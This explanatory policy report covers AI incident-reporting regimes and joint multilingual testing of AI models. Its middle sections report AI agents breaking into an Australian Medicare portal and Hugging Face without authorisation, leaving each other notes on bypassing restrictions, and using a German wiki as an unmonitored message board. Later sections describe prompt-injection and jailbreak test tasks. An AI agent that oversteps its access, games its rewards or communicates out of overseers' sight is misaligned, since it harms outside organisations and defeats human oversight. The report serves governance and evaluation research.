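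Microsoft is the most direct in calling for legal requirements. It wants internal tests, independent assessments and government tests to work together, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It wants the law to require government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. It also wants legislators to let governments impose further limits, including restrictions on access to computing power, if a capability became too dangerous.

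Microsoft's incident-reporting plan would partly solve the problem of near misses. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, while a separate, protected channel would carry reports of near misses and other warning signals. Microsoft also wants countries to include the same basic facts in their incident reports, so that an official in Chile could read an American report without first working out how the two countries' definitions differ.

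OpenAI wants governments to set security requirements for developers, the firms that host models and the organisations that use them, with each responsible for the systems it controls. One reason it gives is its own security failure, in which the agents that broke into Hugging Face also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI also promised proposals on "pacing the frontier", which would combine joint action by the labs with government intervention. Competition law could become an obstacle to such joint action.

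At the Security Council, Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Bengio asked for independent experts to judge such evidence, but Xinhua's summary of Altman's remarks includes no such request.

These documents are good evidence of what companies are willing to request in public. They don't show that the proposed rules would work, or that the companies would support a particular bill containing them. Microsoft also wants governments to build on industry standards and involve industry experts from the start. Under its proposal, governments would keep final authority, but companies would still have considerable influence over the tests they must pass.

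### Who judges the companies?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay a product while its rivals release theirs, so it has a financial reason to interpret ambiguous test results in the model's favor. The Forum cannot easily correct for this, since all six people on the board listed in its annual report work for member companies. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, having the information and the experts was not enough to make the company heed the warnings.

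The companies reply that they would lose customers if their products were unsafe. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". That incentive is real when customers can see the harm and trace it to a supplier, but it is much weaker for a near miss inside a laboratory or for harm to people who never bought the product. The auditors and board committees in the Accord are a better answer, though each company would still choose and pay its own auditor. Amodei himself described the Accord as only "a start".

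### Companies outside the group

Hugging Face was not a member of the Forum when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so the agreement gave it no right to a warning. The Forum also does not include xAI or any Chinese or European developer. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. These conditions are sensible for a group that exchanges working attacks, but they exclude many organisations that such attacks could hurt.

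The Forum replies that a narrow group can share more candidly, and that it will expand sharing gradually. In February 2026 it said it intended to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. It also plans to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Other companies have organised separately through the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members when it proposed its own guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

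The planned standards authority raises a similar concern about competition. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of evaluations, although the authority's standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that the founders will write rules that smaller rivals, particularly open-model developers, cannot afford to meet and did not help draft. The founders could reduce that risk by giving outsiders votes on the standards, but have not settled how membership will work.

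### What the public can see

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how companies implement and use the Forum's agreement "unclear", and the Forum's 2026 documents supply only some of them. In its defence, the Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lost business. Keeping the text of a working jailbreak secret also protects the public.

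The Forum also argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports, which could overwhelm officials with minor events. But as long as the Forum's own channel is closed to governments, only the company concerned and five competitors might know about a near miss. Microsoft's proposal for protected sharing would be an improvement if governments could receive the warnings too.

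At the Security Council, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, proposed requiring companies to share the full transcripts of what their agents did, so that others could learn from an attack. A transcript may contain passwords or an attack method that still works, so companies would have to edit some transcripts before sharing them.

Aviation shows that a confidential scheme can still inform the public. NASA collects safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The Forum could start more simply by publishing each year how many warnings its members sent, how quickly they arrived and how many led to a fix. These figures would not help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

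## Whether warnings reach the governments that need them

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental AI agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and continued its search there, running commands and retrieving internal files. OpenAI had not authorised any of this. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The company took 84 days to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a public inbox.

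In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order. The timeline below also includes the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's other large incident of the summer, because it led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face dates come from Fortune (2026), and some details of the government's response come from Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

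| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 9 July | Other OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible; it later reviews its earlier test and training runs |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security staff have a record of the Medicare breach |
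| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
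| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

For roughly the first 55 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach either. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia. The warning then took about nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29-day delay.

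OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give Australia a full account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Even after the delay, its account was inaccurate. In the September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

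The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then led a review. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of the first notice inadequate. It also criticises the government's procedures, which suited malicious hacking but not a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

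### The other incidents of 2026

Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI did tell JFrog, a software company, about the flaw the agents had exploited in its product, and JFrog fixed it, according to Fortune (2026).

But in May, OpenAI agents in training had already left each other notes about how to get around restrictions. The company did not explain this publicly until August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Another developer or a government tester could have used information about this kind of near miss to check its own agents before July.

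Two outside researchers uncovered another incident from May by searching the internet. They found 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. OpenAI already knew about the incident and had declined to disclose it. Fortune (2026) reported that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the European reporting duty produced an early warning or OpenAI reported the incident after it became public.

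OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare breach when two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to it after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that the company refused to answer. OpenAI replied on 31 August, at least 19 days after it learned of the Medicare breach. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called that reply insufficient.

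By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The consequences varied widely. For example, agents failed to break into the US Department of Education's website, and copied data from the Securities and Exchange Commission that was already public. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, but did not name them.

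These disclosures are a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. OpenAI searched its old records and published what it found, so its list is longer than that of a company that never looked. But the disclosures do show that the three main cases came to light through a victim, two researchers and the developer's own review, and that no government discovered any of them.

### Who would have had to tell Australia?

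Suppose that OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August and that each form of governance applied in turn. Any deadline in the table runs from that day.

| Form of governance | Who would have had to tell whom | By when | What would have stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| International institution, if members had to report | The US government would tell the institution, which would tell Australia | A date set by the members | OpenAI telling the US government, unless American law required it |
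| Network of willing governments | Nobody | No deadline | Every warning, from OpenAI or from another government |
| California's law, and New York's from 2027 | Nobody, because the breach injured no one | No deadline | Every warning |
| European law and Code of Practice | Possibly OpenAI to the EU AI Office | 17 August, if the breach met the Code's five-day category | Any warning to Australia |
| Australia's planned law | OpenAI to the Australian government | "Rapidly", with no number of days yet | Possibly warnings about near misses |
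| Industry self-governance | Nobody | No deadline | Every warning |

Among existing laws, the European rules come closest to addressing this problem, but they may not have applied here, because they concern models on the EU market and the agent used an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Even if the AI Office had received a report, it could have passed confidential details to the Australian government only under a confidentiality arrangement.

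An international institution that placed duties only on states would have had a similar gap, because no federal law required OpenAI to report to the US government, which cannot forward a report it never receives. Bengio's proposal avoids this problem because companies themselves would report all security incidents.

Australia was well connected to other governments. It belongs to the Network of AI institutes and the Five Eyes, and it had an agreement with UK AISI. But partners can only pass on what developers have told them. The alert pledges in the Paris Declaration came later, and Australia did not sign them. The Frontier Model Forum's channel would not have helped either, because it does not cover incidents.

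Australian law already had reporting rules for hacking, but they put the duty to report on victims. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, for instance, has a section on ransomware reporting for businesses that pay a ransom. This makes sense when the attacker is a criminal group, because criminals won't report themselves. In the Medicare case, the victim did not know about the attack, while the company responsible for it had the logs.

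The government had begun to change this before the public heard about the Medicare breach. By 18 September, its draft national standards for AI included a duty to report "rogue" incidents (cmwlsn, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026). On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

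Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the official reviewers recommended that the government consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour as well as hacking, and explore ways to support reports of near misses. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but the words "consider" and "explore" leave the scope of the reporting duty open.

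### From detection to follow-up

A notification system must take a warning through six steps: detection, severity grading, first notice, confirmation, onward warning and follow-up. The Medicare warning had problems at nearly every step.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs. It has since said that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If that is right, better monitoring could remove most of the 55 days, which a reporting deadline would not shorten. A system also needs a way for victims and outside researchers to submit warnings, since they found two of the main cases of 2026.

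Someone at the company then has to grade the incident's severity. A simple scale might have four levels: odd behaviour inside a sandbox, a failed attempt to get into someone else's system, a successful break-in, and continuing harm. The grade should reflect what could have happened as well as what did. OpenAI decided that its agents' contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its threshold for disclosure, because the access seemed consistent with what any member of the public could do. But it also said that attempts to bypass the institute's access controls had failed. According to Information Age, the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the institute. OpenAI's threshold therefore excluded a near miss that came just before the serious breach.

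The sender should issue a short first notice early, covering which system is affected, when the event took place, whether it is still going on and what the recipient should check. The sender should mark the notice as preliminary, so that nobody mistakes an early finding for a final one, and send it to a contact point with staff on duty, since an agency may check its public inbox only once a day, as Services Australia did.

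A recipient confirms a notice by acknowledging it, testing the claim and asking for evidence. Services Australia tested the claim reasonably quickly, confirming the flaw four days after reading the email. But it took 11 days to contact OpenAI, which had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Passing on a warning requires working out who else is at risk. In this case, those at risk included the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research and the Victorian Department of Health, because OpenAI's agents had retrieved data from both. If the flaw is in widely used software, the supplier should hear first, then other users. Ministers need different information from technicians. An official deciding whether to take a hospital system offline needs to know the risk and the likely repair time, but not how the attack works.

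In the follow-up report, the company corrects its first notice, explains the cause and says what it has changed. OpenAI's correction about credentials belongs in this report. Officials can then compare the case with others if all the reports contain the same kinds of facts.

The OECD designed a common form for that purpose. Its framework for reporting AI incidents, from February 2025, has 29 criteria in eight groups, seven of them mandatory for anyone using the form. They cover such things as the date, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI system and its task. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. Near misses count as hazards. (This form is separate from the OECD's reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct.)

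With the OECD's form, an official in Kenya could compare an Australian case with a Canadian one. But the framework is voluntary, sets no deadline for reports, and has no duty officer to receive them. The OECD based it partly on databases of past incidents and product recalls. It suits follow-up reports better than first notices, because a company may know only a few of the 29 facts on the form when it first reports an incident.

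### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, when radiation had already set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also tell them the time, place and nature of the accident, then update them on the release, the weather and any protective measures. Each member state names a contact point that must be available at all times. The IAEA tests these arrangements with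 regular exercises.

The convention seems to work best when a state has little to gain from silence. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the 2011 earthquake, when the world's attention was already on Japan. In autumn 2017, by contrast, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify. The convention has no penalties, and it lets each state decide whether to report nuclear weapons accidents.

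Radiation from Chernobyl drifted across borders, where instruments detected it, but the Medicare portal gave off no such signal to alert the Australian government. A weather map shows which countries lie in the path of a radioactive cloud, whereas the record of which countries an AI agent has reached is in the developer's logs. A government also usually knows about its own power stations, while the United States had no legal right to be told about OpenAI's agents. The part of the nuclear system that governments could copy most easily is the contact point that is always open.

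### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which World Health Organization (WHO) members revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, set out a more precise procedure. National officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. They ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always notify WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox.

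WHO can act on news reports or tips without waiting for the government concerned. It can ask the country to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. This matters because governments have often been slow. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for verification the next day, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO concluded in 2021 that the alert system was too slow.

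A quick warning doesn't guarantee quick action either. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. A country can also suffer for reporting openly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days several governments had banned flights from southern Africa.

Emily Chan and colleagues found in 2010 that the typical gap between the start of an outbreak and its discovery had fallen from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. But the regulations only took effect in 2007, so they cannot explain most of that fall, and better laboratories and the internet probably did more.

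The two-out-of-four test is worth borrowing for AI. The criteria might be whether the harm could be serious, whether the behaviour was unexpected, whether it affected another country, and whether the same model or flaw could cause trouble elsewhere. The Medicare breach was unexpected and crossed a border, so OpenAI would have had to report it, even though its direct effects were minor. The comparison with disease fails on detection, because doctors in any country can notice an outbreak and send samples to a laboratory, but outsiders cannot examine an experimental model on OpenAI's servers. The regulations also place the duty to report on states, which assumes that the state knows about the incident.

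### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hillside near Washington while preparing to land, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

NASA's confidential reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, grew out of this accident. Unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA has no power to punish the people who report. Its analysts can call them to clarify the facts before removing their names, and NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The FAA generally won't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

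The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, so the promise of confidentiality persuades people to use it. It is less clear how many accidents the system has prevented, because reporting is voluntary and a rise in reports may reflect more danger or just more willingness to report.

Information about near misses also has to lead to action. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then examined data the FAA already had access to and found more than 15,000 cases of planes and helicopters passing close to each other at the same airport in just over three years.

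Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on the same routes, so an anonymous report could come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the description of an agent or a test might identify the company. Reporting can also save a pilot's licence, whereas an AI engineer who reports a near miss gets no similar benefit and may annoy their employer. An AI scheme would have to protect individual staff as well as companies.

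### Would a duty produce too many reports, or too little candour?

Critics worry that companies would report everything as a precaution. This happens in finance, where American institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. AI agents could lead to a similar number of reports. If officials asked for reports of every oddity in billions of runs, they would never find the Medicare breach among them.

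Companies could grade reports by severity, sending an immediate notice when an agent gets into an outsider's system without permission and a monthly summary of failed attempts. OpenAI has published 19 cases, which suggests that such a threshold would give officials a manageable number of reports from one developer, though OpenAI chose which cases to disclose. Regulators would also need to tell companies which reports were useful and adjust the threshold accordingly.

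The worry about candour is better founded. After the Hugging Face disclosure, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law and asked it to preserve evidence. Alabama later sent a subpoena. Lawyers who saw this might advise other companies to say as little as possible. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could also discourage companies from searching their old records, the kind of search that revealed the Medicare breach.

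But companies have not been very candid under voluntary reporting either. OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Australia, and it still waited 29 days. Legislators could counter the incentive to stay silent by punishing late or false reports more severely than the incidents themselves, and by protecting companies that promptly report what they find in old records. Requiring companies to keep logs and monitor agents would make discovery harder to avoid.

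Australia's 2024 cybersecurity reforms offer a model for this protection. According to the Parliament of Australia, they introduced "limited use" obligations for the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate. These restrict what the two bodies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, so that the company can ask for help without giving a regulator material to use against it. The official reviewers suggested something similar for AI developers, along with a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The two ideas are compatible, but a company deciding whether to send a notice will want to know beforehand whether prosecutors could use it.

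### Evidence that faster notice reduces harm

The Medicare breach was over before OpenAI knew about it, so faster notice would not have stopped it, but it would have given Services Australia more time to close the flaw before someone else found it. The agency was strengthening its systems by 14 September, three days after reading the email. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 13 August and the agency had reacted as quickly, the work would have begun about four weeks earlier. Those weeks mattered only if someone else used the flaw in the meantime. Albanese said there had been no broader compromise of the network, which suggests that the delay did little further damage in this case.

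A better test would need the same dates for many incidents: when each began, when the developer discovered it, when the first notice arrived, when the recipient acted and when the flaw was closed. It would also need a record of any harm that occurred after the developer discovered the incident, since that is the harm an earlier warning could have prevented.

Researchers could follow a single flaw that affected several organisations, some of which heard about it earlier than others. If the early recipients fixed it sooner and suffered fewer later intrusions, that would be good evidence that faster warnings reduce harm. Researchers could also compare similar incidents before and after a reporting deadline changes, for example when New York's 72-hour rule begins in January 2027. Simply comparing fast reports with slow ones would be misleading, because companies are likely to report the worst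 incidents first, and fast reporting might therefore appear to go with greater harm.

Governments can test part of the warning system without waiting for another breach. The institutes in the Network could send each other a practice alert on a Friday evening and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to disconnect a system. This would identify inboxes that nobody reads until the next day, though it would not show how much harm a real warning prevents.

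## What joint testing has shown so far

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network published three joint tests of AI models. They wanted to learn how to test together, and cared more about the method than the scores. Models have since improved so much that the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the lessons about method have lasted better. Two of them, recording every change to a test and checking automated grades against human ones, are now in the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

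| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All ten members | All members except the US |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two AI agents for fraud and data leaks, two models for hacking, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, exam questions | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud and data leaks; hacking |
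| Languages | 14, in the exam questions only | 10 for harmful requests | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Runs | Not stated | One per language; ten attempts at each hacking task | One per language; ten attempts at each hacking task |
| Graders of open-ended answers | None needed | One language model, then people | Two language models, then people |

### November 2024: three scores for one model

The first exercise was a trial run before the Network's first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the text, to check whether the model invents one. MMMLU contains exam questions in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that GSM8K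 and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate strong models, but this did not matter much because the members were studying the testing process.

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Yet Singapore scored 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they fixed both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore used them all, the fixes added about 83 correct answers without any change in the model.

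On the reading test, the institutes deliberately chose different instructions. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model's F1 score was 73.3. (An F1 score falls when an answer leaves out something correct or adds something wrong.) Singapore's institute added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US institute asked the model to reason first and spent time refining detailed instructions, which brought the score to 82.7. These defensible choices produced scores more than nine points apart.

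Only the United States ran the exam questions. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the Americans had written all the worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests. They also discussed registering a test plan in advance, so that nobody could adjust the method after seeing the results.

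### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the language tests in the second exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks. Singapore tested two open-weight models with these prompts. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language then made the final judgement.

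People judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, averaged across languages. Acceptance rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but none was more than about 10 to 15 percentage points lower. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

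The automated grader's ratings differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu answers, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The automated grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person, and the model mentioned legal issues but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader classified this as a factual answer with a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

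An accurately translated prompt can still be an invalid test. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright. The Canadian team translated it into Cantonese and graded the answers under Canadian law. Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired at the start of 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong.

The UK led a separate hacking test of Mistral Large. It used Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in English and Korean, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. The model attempted each item ten times, producing 800 Cybench samples and 130,000 French ones. The members' summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no success rates for these tests. The members reported that agreeing on instructions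 and software beforehand saved them time compared with November.

The members also listed several weaknesses in the tests. They ran each language test only once, although trial runs in English and Japanese had given consistent results. Some languages had few human graders, and graders could still disagree even with detailed guides. The members warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe or unsafe to release.

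### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise was the largest. The members published the results when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leaks, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending money, so mistakes did no harm.

The agent faced three kinds of task. In the first, a user asked for something malicious, and the agent had to refuse. The second was an ordinary request with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, which the agent had to ignore. The third was an ordinary request that the agent could easily handle badly. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

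*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are far below those in the February exercise, but the models and tasks were different. A failure did not always mean danger. In English, the agent failed about 30% of the ordinary tasks because it could not carry them out.

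A pass could be misleading too. The agents fell for fewer hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If that is right, a government that tested an agent in a less common language might think it was safe when it was only less capable in that language.

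Weak safeguards in one language can also help criminals. In one task, Kenya's institute told both agents to pose as a phone company and get a customer to change their mobile money PIN through a fake link. Both refused in English but complied in Telugu.

In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each Cybench task and each of 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark. The stronger model succeeded on about 10% of Cybench attempts and 68% of InterCode attempts. The testers then changed one setting at a time. New instructions made little difference, and neither did removing a tool, because the models found workarounds.

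Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, though this is no longer true of the strongest models. Based on this result, the testers recommended finding the point where a comparable model's score stops rising and setting the token limit above it. That advice still holds.

The transcripts also showed signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The models could have worked around many of these faults, but their scores probably still understate what they could do.

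Results also varied between attempts at the same task. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the InterCode tasks, and the other model did so in 57%. This variation is a reason to be cautious about the fraud and data-leak results, which come from a single run. The testers found that five attempts gave nearly as precise an estimate of the success rate as ten.

Even with nine participants, the published findings contained a mistake. In the detailed results, Model E's success rate fell as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. But the report's list of key findings attributes this drop to Model F, and so does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary. A tester who read only the summary would therefore be wrong about how temperature affected both models.

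### How automated grading changed a result

Japan's institute graded one agent's English results by hand and compared its grades with those of an automated judge. The table shows Japan's published percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passes, human graders | Passes, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Ordinary request with a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
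| Ordinary request that is easy to handle unsafely | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All tasks | 156 | 88 (56%) | 88 (56%) |

The totals match only because two differences cancelled out. The automated judge passed the agent on 15 more malicious requests than people did, and on 15 fewer tasks with hidden instructions. Comparing only the totals would make the judge look accurate. On the tasks with hidden instructions, the agent's pass rate was 66% when people graded the transcripts and 26% when the automated judge graded the same ones. A hospital that wanted an agent to read incoming email might have rejected this one because of the lower figure. A bank worried about customers using the agent for fraud would have been too reassured by the judge's results on malicious requests.

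Testers need to check an automated judge separately for each language and kind of task, because its errors vary too much for a fixed correction to work. On the same kind of hidden-instruction tasks in Farsi, Canada found that one automated judge disagreed with people only 4% of the time. UK AISI reported that, across all languages and tasks, the two judges in the exercise disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese they were too strict.

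Human grades are also an imperfect standard. The weaker agent passed 12% of 25 ordinary English-language requests in Australia's analysis and 28% in Japan's, a difference of four tasks. This may be partly because some graders failed an agent when its tools broke, while others excluded the task.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Joint testing could help countries with few testers of their own, but only if they learn to run tests themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined this by using the published reports to record what each of the ten members did in each of the three exercises. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

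| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Designed something new | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| US, Japan | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all eight cases where an institute led, it also ran models. In the 14 cases where an institute had a recorded role but did not lead, it ran models only five times. The rest mostly worked on results that a lead institute had produced on its own system. (The remaining seven records are for members whose part in the first exercise the reports don't describe.)

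Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises, from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges.

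National wealth does not fully explain which countries ran the models. Canada is rich, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. Singapore led all three although no leading frontier developer is based there, so other countries without one can also become capable testers if they invest in staff and computing.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' and don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Japan helped lead the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor that ran no models.

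Dividing the work this way can make sense. It would be wasteful for ten institutes to each build a testing system, and an institute with four people may do more good by writing tasks that nobody else could write. But such an institute can't check a worrying result for itself, or continue the work if the lead institute loses interest.

For open-weight models, some obstacles are already quite low. Singapore put the prompts from the language tests online along with its free testing software, so Kenya could repeat that exercise without asking permission, though it would need computing power and staff time. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing that they could document. Useful work doesn't always require much computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time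 to train and test speech recognition models for African languages.

Closed models are harder to test. Of the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues also studied, none had documented access to a model before its release. Several relied on free credits from AI or cloud companies. These credits expire and the companies need not renew them, so even tests after release may have to stop.

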